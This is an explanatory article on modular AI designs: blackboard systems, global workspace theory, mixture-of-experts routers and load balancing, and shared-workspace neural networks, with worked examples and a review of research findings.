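# Modular AI systems that share attention among specialised parts, and what they mean for capability and safety

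## Modules, attention and the idea of a shared workspace

A modular AI system divides its work among parts that each do one kind of job, and it needs a way to decide which part acts and what the others see. Speech-recognition programs of the 1970s worked this way. Psychologists adopted the design as a theory of the human mind, and engineers have since brought it back into AI, in forms ranging from small sub-networks inside one model to teams of AI agents. People who favour such designs argue that they make AI more capable, since specialists can combine for tasks that none of them could do alone. They also argue that a small shared channel makes a system easier to oversee, because a human can inspect what passes through it. Both arguments depend on how separate the parts really are and what each part does with the messages it receives.

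### What makes something a module

A module, or specialist, is a part of a system that does one kind of work and exchanges only limited information with the rest. The limit on exchange matters as much as the specialisation. A subroutine that reads and rewrites every variable in a program may have a job of its own, but nobody can understand or replace it without understanding the rest of the program. Psychologists use a stricter definition. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2001) give three properties of a module: it handles one type of input, it computes without using information held elsewhere in the system ("information encapsulation"), and it runs automatically.

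Real systems meet these conditions to different degrees. Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program from Carnegie-Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its specialists were independent programs, which Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues call knowledge sources in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. One cut the sound into segments, another guessed syllables from the segments, and a third guessed words from the syllables. Each had a condition that determined when it could contribute and an action that made the contribution, and none called another directly. But the word-guesser had nothing to do until syllables appeared, a separate program controlled how many words it could propose, and the program that rated the credibility of guesses ran after every change at every level. Although both were separate pieces of code, the segmenter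 was close to a pure module, while the rater was much less of one because it had to look at everything.

The brain is harder to divide into modules. Some cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys respond selectively to faces even under anaesthesia, and so without attention, which makes them look like a module. When experimenters flash a face and immediately cover it with another image, these cells fire for about 50 milliseconds. When they flash the face just as briefly but leave it uncovered, the cells can fire for up to 350 milliseconds. Dehaene and Naccache argue that activity lasts this long only when attention amplifies it. If they are right, the same cells work first as an isolated module and then, a moment later, as part of a much wider network.

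### Two meanings of attention

In psychology, attention is the selection of what a mind processes further, at the expense of the rest. In one experiment, people following a bouncing basketball can fail to see a man in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) cites this as a case of attention to one thing blocking awareness of another.

In a neural network, attention is a piece of arithmetic: a weighted choice of which information a part receives. The receiving part has a query, a list of numbers that encodes what would be relevant to it. Each possible source has a key, a list of the same length that encodes what the source has to offer, and a value, which is the content it would pass on. The network compares the query *q* with each key *k* by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. It divides the result by the square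 root of the list's length *d*, which keeps the scores in a moderate range. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the receiver gets the weighted sum of the values *v*:

score of source i = (q · kᵢ) / √d

weight of source i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all sources)

output = sum over all sources of (weight of i × vᵢ)

Suppose three modules have match scores of 2, 1 and 0. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is 1, which add up to about 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the modules' values are 10, 20 and 30, the receiver gets about 14.2, a blend weighted towards the first module that still includes a little of the third.

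So attention of this kind need not exclude anything, whereas attention in the psychologist's sense does, as the unseen gorilla shows. If the scores double to 4, 2 and 0, the weights become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A network can learn to make its choice sharper in this way, but softmax alone never reduces a weight to zero. Designers who want real exclusion have to add it, for instance by keeping only the few highest scores.

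Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and built on this operation. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network. Each head runs the calculation above with its own queries, keys and values, and brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head might bring in the name that a pronoun refers to. The feed-forward network processes each token position separately. The heads and the network add their outputs to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model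 converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The residual stream is therefore a common channel of sorts. But the basic design has no isolated, specialised parts and no explicit competition for a place in the channel. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stress this point in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, where they discuss the J-space, a workspace-like structure that Anthropic researchers found in a language model after training.

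### From the blackboard to the global workspace

The shared workspace began as a way to combine different kinds of evidence about what a speaker has said, because no single kind settles it. A listener may be unsure between "till" and "tell" or between "brings" and "rings", and has to weigh sound against grammar and meaning. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, calls Hearsay-II the first blackboard system and dates it to 1971–1976. To combine such evidence, all of Hearsay-II's specialists read from and wrote to one global database, the blackboard. It had levels for segments, syllables, words and phrases, and every entry was a hypothesis with a time span and a credibility rating.

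Erman and colleagues follow one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through the system. The segmenter wrote its segments on the blackboard, which triggered the syllable program. The syllables then triggered the word program, which typically proposed about 50 candidates from the 1,011-word vocabulary at each syllable position. Other programs joined words into sequences and tried to parse them. Some worked in the opposite direction, predicting which words could come before or after a promising phrase and checking the predictions against the sound. The system interpreted 90 percent of its test sentences correctly.

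At any moment, many more actions were waiting than the computer could run. A scheduler estimated how useful each would be and ran the one with the highest priority. Erman and colleagues call this "selective attention", and Hayes-Roth and Lesser describe it as a general attentional control mechanism. It is attention in the psychologist's sense. The scarce resource was processing time, though. The blackboard could hold many rival hypotheses at once, and in that respect it differs from the theory of the mind it helped to inspire.

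Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made the idea of many specialists much more general in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky began developing the theory with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s, and traced many of its ideas to an attempt to make a computer build with children's blocks, using a robot arm and a camera. The book describes a mind as a huge society of simple processes that are each mindless. Minsky called them agents, a word that in AI now usually means a whole system that acts on its own. The processes can differ in purpose, method and how they represent knowledge, and Minsky thought intelligence gets its power from that diversity. The book's 270 short essays offer a way of thinking about minds more than a testable model.

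The cognitive scientist Bernard Baars combined the specialists and the blackboard in a 1988 book that proposed global workspace theory. In passages reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), Baars credits the blackboard systems by name and compares the workspace to a classroom blackboard and a television station. Unconscious specialists compete or cooperate for access to the workspace, and those that get in can broadcast to every other specialist able to understand the message. Baars ties conscious experience closely to this exchange. No single specialist is in charge, and different ones take the lead for different jobs. In later work, Baars describes a theatre in which attention is the spotlight, conscious content is the bright spot on the stage, and the audience in the dark is made up of specialists that receive what happens there.

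A person who smells smoke during a conversation can illustrate the theory's four parts. The first is a set of specialists, such as the circuits for smell, speech and balance, which work in parallel and mostly without awareness. The second is competition for limited access, because the smell and the conversation cannot both hold the workspace. According to lecture slides by Dehaene (2026), only one coalition of processors sends its outputs there at a time. The third is broadcast, which makes the smell available throughout the system if it wins. The fourth is use by the receivers. Memory recalls the pan on the stove, evaluation circuits mark the situation as bad, motor circuits prepare the body to stand, and the language system can produce the sentence "something is burning". A system can have some of these parts without the others. Hearsay-II had specialists, a channel they could all read,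 and receivers that acted on what they found, but it had no small workspace that the specialists had to compete for.

*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) proposes a physical basis for Baars's psychological theory. It suggests that, alongside specialised processors, the brain has a population of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many areas and especially plentiful in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex. These workspace neurons receive signals from the specialists and send back signals that control which specialists' signals get through. In the model, a unit's activity is sigmoid(A × F(D)), where the sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, A is the unit's ordinary input and D is the signal from the workspace. F is 1 when D is zero, rises towards 2 when D is strongly positive and falls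 towards 0 when D is strongly negative, so the workspace can nearly double a specialist's input or cut it to almost nothing.

They tested the model on the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and must name the ink. The simulated network had strong direct connections for reading words and weaker ones for naming colours. Routine reading needed no workspace activity. When the task changed without warning to naming the ink, the network kept reading the word instead. These errors destabilised whatever pattern was active in the workspace. New patterns came and went for about 30 trials until the network settled on one that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it is weak evidence about brains because it used only four colour words.

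In their 2001 paper, Dehaene and Naccache widened the model into a general account. They propose that the workspace gives specialists with no direct connection a common "communication protocol" for reaching each other's content. In their account, workspace patterns arise partly at random, and the organism's goals, context and rewards select among them, without a controller inside the system.

### Ignition

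The neuronal version is most distinctive in its claim that content enters the workspace by ignition, a sudden, all-or-none event in which one set of workspace neurons becomes active together and inhibits the rest. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, describe how this happens in simulations. A stimulus sends a brief wave of activity up through the sensory areas. If the wave is strong enough, feedback from the higher areas amplifies the inputs that produced it, and the loop sustains itself after the stimulus has gone. Otherwise the wave dies away. Trials with a stimulus at the threshold should therefore divide into seen and unseen, with little in between, and Dehaene and Naccache cite experiments in which brain responses do split in this way.

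Other evidence fits too. Mashour and colleagues review studies in which brain activity on seen and unseen trials suddenly diverges around 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. This late response appears for sight, hearing and touch. They also report an unresolved dispute over whether one of the best-known late brain waves reflects awareness itself or later processing, such as preparing a report.

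Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported a harder test in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two rival theories agreed in advance on predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected data from 256 people. Participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Workspace theory predicted a burst of ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Using recordings from inside the skull, the researchers could tell faces from objects by prefrontal activity with about 70 percent accuracy for a few tenths of a second. This agrees with the theory. But they generally found no ignition when the picture vanished, and prefrontal activity carried little information about which way a face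 was turned. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, insensitive instruments cannot explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Supporters of the theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

This result matters less for AI than it may seem. Ferrante and colleagues tested predictions about where and when the workspace should appear in the brain, and they say the theory's computational core is difficult to test directly. An engineer can build a narrow channel that broadcasts its contents regardless of what the prefrontal cortex does. The result does weaken the popular argument that such a channel must be a good design because the brain is known to use one.

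AI designers have three main ways of coordinating specialists. The first is a router, a small learned function that selects which specialists process a given input and sends it only to them. Mashour and colleagues call the brain's workspace a distributed "router", but in AI the word has this narrower sense. The second is a shared workspace, a channel of limited size that all the specialists can read and compete to write to. The third links whole AI agents, either through a manager that hands out tasks and merges the results or through a shared record that every agent can read.

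## Routers that send each input to a few specialists

The most common way to divide a language model into parts is the mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces a transformer's feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts to run. Unlike softmax attention, it excludes the rest completely.

### From scores to a weighted sum

The router is usually a single grid of learned numbers, with one row *r* for each expert. When a token's vector *x* reaches the layer, the router scores every expert by comparing *x* with that expert's row, much as attention compares a query with a key. It keeps the *k* highest scores, and a softmax turns them into weights. Each selected expert *E* then processes *x*, and the layer adds up the weighted results:

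score of expert i = rᵢ · x

weight of expert i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over the k selected experts)

output = sum over the k selected experts of (weight of i × Eᵢ(x))

Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and *k* is 2. The router keeps the first two, and the other two do not run. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the weights of the first two are 7.39/10.11 and 2.72/10.11, or about 0.73 and 0.27. If these experts output 10 and 20 at some position in the vector, the layer's output there is about 12.7.

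*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting the experts, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde describe in *RouterInterp* (2026). The same two experts would then get weights of about 0.61 and 0.22. The ratio of the weights stays the same, but the layer's output is smaller.

Every mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so a token gets a new selection of experts at each layer. Neighbouring tokens may go to different experts. Many models also have a few shared experts that process every token.

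### More parameters for the same computation

The idea is older than today's language models. According to *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), in 2017 Shazeer and colleagues added experts to an LSTM, a type of network that language models used before transformers, and scaled it to 137 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 simplified the routing by sending each token to one expert, and it had more than a trillion parameters.

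Such models have two parameter counts. The total includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters that run for a given token, which are those in the selected experts and everything outside the expert layers. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, whose weights anyone can download, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, or about 3.7 percent of the total. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and that its weights were released in July 2026.

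Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure how much computation this saves compared with an ordinary "dense" model, which runs all its parameters on every token. They compared the computation each design needed to reach the same prediction error. The advantage of experts grew as the model used a smaller share of them per token, and as the training budget increased. From these trends, they predicted that a design that activates 3.1 percent of its experts would need less than a seventh of the computation of a dense model. To test this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion total parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The model with experts reached a slightly lower error and did slightly better on benchmarks, with less than a seventh of the computation.

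That is good evidence that routing makes a model more capable for a given amount of computation. However, the model with experts needed more memory, because it had nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model and the hardware has to store all of them, including those that a particular token never uses. The result does not depend on each expert having a role that a person would recognise.

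### Why routers collapse, and two remedies

Unless something corrects it, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Early in training, the experts differ only by chance. An expert that the router happens to select more often gets more updates and improves faster, so the router learns to score it even higher. An expert that the router never selects has no effect on the output, so training can't improve it. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this imbalance wastes the neglected experts' parameters and slows the layer down. The layer slows because engineers usually put different experts on different chips, and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest chip.

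The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the prediction error that training minimises. For *N* experts, the usual formula is:

balancing loss = α × N × (sum over all experts of fᵢ × Pᵢ)

Here *f* is the fraction of tokens sent to an expert, *P* is the average probability the router gave that expert, and α sets how strongly training favours balance. Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them, and α is ignored. If the router splits the tokens evenly, each expert contributes 0.25 × 0.25, and multiplying the sum by the number of experts gives 1. The result rises to 2 if the router confidently sends half the tokens to each of two experts, and to 4 if it confidently sends them all to one. Training cannot adjust *f* smoothly, because *f* is calculated by counting yes-or-no selections, but it can lower *P*, and it pushes hardest on the experts with the largest *f*.

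The balancing penalty makes the load more even. In experiments on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) found that a measure of imbalance settled at 2.48 with the penalty and 6.14 without it. But the penalty gives the router a second goal, and *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) notes that the change that would even out the load can conflict with the change that would improve the predictions.

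The newer remedy, described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), leaves the training goal unchanged and adds a separate number, called a bias, to each expert's score just before the router picks the top *k*. During training, the bias goes down slightly for an overloaded expert and up slightly for an underused one. In the example above, suppose the second expert's bias has fallen to −0.4 and the third's has risen to 0.2. Their adjusted scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the router now picks the third expert instead of the second. In the usual version, the bias affects only the selection. The weights still come from the original scores of 2.0 and 0.5, which give about 0.82 and 0.18.

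*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that, with bias adjustment switched on, load imbalance rose sharply as the number of experts grew. It measured imbalance as the load on the busiest expert divided by the average load. The experiments used a single fixed step size for the bias, so a better-tuned step size might reduce the imbalance.

### How balancing can work against specialisation

Dividing work evenly among specialists is different from dividing it sensibly. If a tenth of the training text is computer code, an ideal code specialist should be active when code arrives and inactive otherwise. Whether the balancing loss allows this depends on how much text the balance is measured over.

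Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, found that common training software balances the use of experts over too few passages at a time. The software divides each training batch among many chips and calculates the balancing loss separately on each. One chip may hold only a few passages, often from the same subject. If they are all code, the loss still pushes the router to spread them evenly over all the experts, which prevents a code specialist from forming. The team fixed this by adding up how often each expert was used across chips and balancing the whole batch instead.

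The first test used a model with 3.4 billion parameters. Widening the balancing window from 4 passages to 512 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.17 to 8.04. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 41.6 to 43.5 percent. A model with 15 billion parameters improved from 48.1 to 54.3 percent on school mathematics problems. Experts also specialised by subject when the window was wide. Many processed over 20 percent of the mathematics tokens, whereas no expert processed more than 15 percent of the tokens in code or mathematics with the narrow window.

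A wide window contains more tokens and more subjects than a narrow one, and either could explain the gain. To separate them, the team calculated the loss on a small random sample of tokens from the whole batch, which had the size of the narrow window and the variety of the wide one. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the gain came from variety. Bias adjustment also benefited from a wider window, with perplexity falling from 8.52 to 8.08.

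Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest a mechanism. The vectors of different tokens often share a component that pulls them towards the same experts. They prove, for a simplified case, that a router can minimise the balancing loss only by ignoring this shared component. In a small batch from one subject, the component may be what identifies the subject. They found a router that suppresses the component in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, and none in a model trained without such a loss. The two models also used different training algorithms, so this comparison cannot show that the loss caused the suppression.

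The conflict between specialisation and balance is avoidable in principle. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that strongly specialised experts can share the tokens out perfectly evenly, though it does not show that training will find such an arrangement. Together with Qiu and colleagues' results, this suggests that the conflict comes from enforcing balance on small, uniform batches.

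### What experts specialise in

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an early open-weight model of this kind, found no obvious division of its experts by subject, such as one network for medicine and another for law, although the word "expert" suggests one. The OpenMoE project concluded the same year that routing depended mainly on the token itself and hardly at all on its context.

Later work confirms the OpenMoE finding only for the layers nearest the input. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) found that token identity dominated routing in the first layers but not in the middle ones. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming one. The two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. This happens because the router's arithmetic gives similar vectors similar scores.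 In early layers, a token's vector mostly encodes which token it is, but by the later layers attention has mixed in information from the surrounding text.

Routing may depend more on grammar than on subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the MMLU questions into nine fields and measured how much routing weight each expert received in each field. In all three models they tested, a group of two to five experts per layer ranked near the top by routing weight across the fields. At one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5 percent of the weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went repeatedly to members of this "standing committee", while technical terms were spread over many other experts.

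The format of the test could produce much of the committee's share. By default, the researchers recorded the routing at the last token of each question. Routers usually give most of the weight at any one token to a few experts, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in the same way. The researchers also tried switching the committee off in one layer at a time. Correct answers fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent in the layers they highlight, and the model often gave no answer. These experts clearly matter, but the researchers did not switch off equally large groups of other experts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the committee matters more than other groups of the same size.

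In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts divide the work more finely, with each doing a narrow task. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages in which it changed the residual stream most. A language model then described the expert's job in one sentence. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. Another completed chemical word endings, and a third responded to the administrative geography of Iran. To test each description, they ran the language model again and had it use the description to tell 10 new passages that activated the expert from 10 that did not. Most descriptions got an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines the share of selected passages that are right with the share of right passages that are selected, and a perfect score is 1.

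The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could predict when an expert would act. For an expert described as completing idioms, they wrote sentences such as "We need to address the elephant in the room" and checked whether the expert helped to produce "room". They tested 30 experts in OLMoE, a small research model that uses 8 of 64 experts per token. In most cases the expert was among the top eight contributors, where a randomly chosen expert would be only about an eighth of the time. The descriptions therefore give some real information about when an expert runs and what it does.

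Lasy and colleagues dispute how much they capture. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into many features, most of them with a recognisable meaning. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert on a single subject would have one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. At the deepest layer they tested in each model, experts averaged 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

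On this view, an expert is a bundle of narrow specialities with little in common. Lasy and colleagues think this may be useful because topics such as herbs and C code rarely occur together, so one network can learn to handle both without much interference. Balancing over small batches could also produce these bundles, since it would scatter related material across experts. Neither explanation has been tested directly, though the first fits what researchers know about how single neurons come to represent several concepts.

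Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. With 10 positive and 10 negative passages, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, where doing so gives only 0.26. On this harder test, the method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, while descriptions built from many separate features scored 0.49 and 0.60.

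Herbst and colleagues also chose different passages from Lasy and colleagues. They used those in which an expert had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues sampled from all the passages in which the router selected it. An expert could do one recognisable thing where its effect is largest and many other things elsewhere. That would reconcile most of the findings and fit the evidence that some experts respond preferentially to one language, since those experts may still be used mostly for something else. A description based on all of an expert's passages matters more to anyone who wants to understand or check a model, because a label that covers only the largest effects leaves out most of what the expert does.

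Routing would be hard to predict from a text's subject even with a good description of each expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick collected answers that 60 reasoning models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions, and ran them through three models with experts. Answers to the same question by two different reasoning models shared only about 60 percent of their most-used experts, no more than answers by one reasoning model to two different questions. How a text is written seems to affect routing about as much as its subject does.

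They also found that gpt-oss-20b's later layers used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began writing an answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10 percent but did much more damage on the answers. Looking only at how prompts were routed would therefore have wrongly suggested that most of those experts were unnecessary.

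### What the router leaves uncoordinated

Experts are better isolated than they are specialised, so they meet only half of the definition of a module well. In the formula, each expert's output depends only on *x* and its own parameters, so experts within a layer exchange nothing. If the router selects two experts, both start from the same vector, neither has access to the other's result, and the layer adds their outputs together.

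Suppose, as a best case, that one expert specialised in legal terms and another in Spanish grammar. The router could select both for a word in a Spanish contract. But if the legal meaning should change how the grammar expert treats the word, that expert has no way to take it into account. The next layer can use the combined result, but its experts are different and receive a sum that does not record which expert contributed what.

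Hearsay-II's scheduler also chose what to run next, but its specialists could then respond to one another's hypotheses on the blackboard. Experts compete at an earlier stage than the specialists in global workspace theory, because the router chooses which experts will run before any of them has produced a result. The selected experts' outputs then all go into the residual stream without further competition.

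## Networks built with a shared workspace

Since 2019, researchers have built networks whose modules can exchange information, which the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer cannot do. In the first of these networks, modules read from one another directly. Later networks gave them a shared workspace, the limited channel that global workspace theory considers central to the mind. Most of these networks are small and learn artificial tasks, so their results are stronger evidence that the mechanisms work than that large models need them.

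### Modules that update only when the input is relevant

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Goyal, Lamb and colleagues designed a recurrent network that is divided from the start into modules with separate memories. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. Normally, every part of the state can affect every other part at each step. This works badly for some problems, such as predicting the paths of six balls that move independently except when they collide. An ordinary network would have to learn to set five-sixths of its connections to exactly zero to keep six processes fully separate.

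At each step, the modules first compete for the input. Each module forms a query from its own state and compares it with the real input and with a dummy input made of zeros. A softmax divides the module's attention between the two, and the modules that give the real input the largest share win. For example, if the designer allows four of six modules to run, and the six give the real input 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 of their attention, the first four update their states and the other two keep theirs unchanged.

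Each winner then updates with its own parameters, without any information from the others. Only after that does it read from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, which may hold something from earlier that has now become useful. For a winning module *k* with state *h*:

independent update: h̃ₖ = LSTMₖ(hₖ, what module k read from the input)

after communication: new hₖ = h̃ₖ + sum over all modules j of (weight of j for k × vⱼ)

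The weights come from comparing queries and keys, as in a transformer. Unlike the experts of the previous section, these modules retain information from their own past and can use one another's results.

In one test, networks had to read a short string of characters, wait through a series of blanks, and then reproduce the string. After training with 50 blanks, the modular network still made no measurable error with 200. A transformer's error rose from zero to 0.54, and two LSTMs' errors rose to 3.56 and 4.32. The best of the other networks, which had several memory slots that all interacted, had an error of 0.13.

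In a second test, the networks received images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They were trained on images of 14 by 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones. At 19 by 19 pixels, the modular network with four of its six modules active got 73.4 percent right, compared with 51.6 percent for a transformer and 54.2 percent for the best alternative. The result depended heavily on how many modules were active. With five, accuracy fell to 43.1 percent, below all but one of the alternatives, and with all six it was 56.2 percent. These figures average only three training runs, so chance may explain part of the uneven pattern.

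Goyal and colleagues also removed parts of the design and found that communication between modules and competition for input both contributed to the benefit. Performance on the copying and digit tasks was much worse without communication. Removing the competition substantially lowered scores on Atari games, though they stayed above those of an LSTM.

### Writing to a few slots and broadcasting them

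Direct exchange between modules takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, and it doesn't give them a common picture of the situation. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced it with a small set of shared memory slots. Modules compete to write to the slots, and all of them can then read what was written.

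In the writing step, each slot forms a query from what it already holds, and each specialist offers a key and a value *v* calculated from its current state. The usual attention calculation gives specialist *i* a weight *a* for slot *j*, and the slot takes in the weighted sum:

new content for slot j = sum over the competing specialists of (aⱼᵢ × vᵢ)

In the soft version of the competition, every specialist gets at least a little weight. In the hard version, only the few with the highest scores may write. Learned gates then control how much of a slot's old content the new content replaces. Since the queries depend on what the slots already hold, earlier messages affect which ones enter the workspace next.

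In the broadcast step, the roles reverse. Each specialist now supplies the query and each slot the key and a value *z*. With *b* as the resulting weights, the specialist adds what it reads to its own state:

new state of specialist i = old state + sum over all slots of (bᵢⱼ × zⱼ)

Each specialist then does its own processing on the new state, and the cycle repeats at the next time step or layer.

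Goyal and colleagues use driving as an illustration. Suppose one specialist detects loud sounds, another tracks the car's position in its lane, and a third watches the distance to the car ahead. Their scores for one slot are 3, 1 and 0, and only the top two may write to it. The sound specialist gets a weight of 0.88, the lane specialist gets 0.12, and the distance specialist is left out. If the lane specialist then scores this slot at 1 and the only other slot at 0, it takes 73 percent of its reading from the slot that mostly holds the sound alert. The alert therefore reaches the lane specialist, although it has no direct connection to the sound specialist.

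The design follows global workspace theory only loosely. Several slots can hold different messages at once, and a single slot can blend messages from several specialists. In the theory, one coalition of specialists at a time occupies the workspace and excludes the others.

A shared workspace takes less computation than pairwise exchange. If 100 specialists each compare themselves with every specialist, that takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, exchanges. With a workspace of eight slots, writing takes 8 × 100 exchanges and reading takes 100 × 8, for a total of 1,600. With 1,000 specialists, the totals are 1,000,000 and 16,000. The number of pairwise exchanges grows with the square of the number of specialists, while the number of exchanges through the workspace grows in proportion to it.

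A shared workspace does not reduce the number of exchanges in small systems. With eight slots and 10 specialists, the workspace needs 160 exchanges, while pairwise reading needs 100. The two methods need the same number at 16 specialists. The efficiency argument applies mainly to transformers, where Goyal and colleagues treat every position in the input as a specialist and there can be thousands of positions.

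A shared workspace is harder to use for text generation. A language model must predict each token from earlier ones only, and a workspace that had already processed the whole text would give it information about the tokens it has to predict. Goyal and colleagues suggest keeping a separate version of the workspace for each position. But if each version has to score all the earlier positions afresh, the total computation again grows with the square of the text's length.

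### What a narrow channel added

The clearest evidence that a limit on size can help comes from a task in which a network predicts the paths of bouncing balls. Goyal and colleagues started from SCOFF, an earlier modular network whose modules communicated in pairs, and replaced that communication with workspaces of different sizes. They measured the prediction error and how cleanly the network assigned different balls to different modules, where 1 is a perfect separation:

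| Communication | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| In pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

With five slots, the error was less than half that of pairwise communication. Two slots did worse than no workspace, and ten did barely better. A narrow channel can therefore improve the division of labour, but the useful range was small here, and a designer would have to find it by trial.

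Images of four handwritten digits in a row gave similar evidence about specialisation. In a network with four modules that communicated in pairs, one module was active for every pixel. With a shared workspace, one module was active mainly around the digits, another covered the gaps between them, and a third covered the areas above and below. Goyal and colleagues show this with a few example images, so the evidence is more illustrative than quantitative.

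The workspace also helped a network of 10 modules apply what it had learned in one Atari game to another. The network trained on one of three games and then on one of twelve others, which made 36 pairs. Its median score was 13 percent higher on the first game and 11 percent higher on the second than that of the same modules without a workspace.

The gains over ordinary transformers were less consistent. Transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate at recognising equilateral triangles and at answering questions about simple coloured shapes. On CATER, a test of locating a small object after other objects have moved and covered it, the standard transformer found the right cell of a 6 by 6 grid 70.8 percent of the time, and the best workspace version did so 71.3 percent of the time. Scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points between runs, so this difference is weak evidence of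 an improvement.

The transformer results are also weaker evidence about modules than the vocabulary suggests. The "specialists" in these models are patches of an image or frames of a video, and the same parameters process all of them. A gain shows that a narrow channel is a good way to share information between positions, not that parts with different skills have learned to cooperate. Better scores also do not prove that the parts rely on the broadcast. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests for that reliance by intervening on the workspace directly.

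### Joining networks that trained separately

All the modules above learned together, so they could develop a common code. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) proposes a workspace for separately trained networks, such as one for images and one for text. Each network represents its input as a compact set of numbers that captures the input's main features. These numbers specify a point in the network's own latent space, so the other network can't use them directly. The paper suggests connecting the networks through a third space, the global latent workspace, with an encoder that translates each network's representations into it and a decoder that translates them back out.

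The main training signal needs no matched examples. The system translates an image representation into the text network's space through the workspace, translates it back, and adjusts itself until the result matches the original. Machine translation researchers had already used this principle, called cycle consistency, to align languages without parallel texts. It can work because different languages describe the same world. In both the French and Japanese representation spaces, the words for "cat" and "dog" are close together and far from the word for "machine", so the two spaces have a similar shape.

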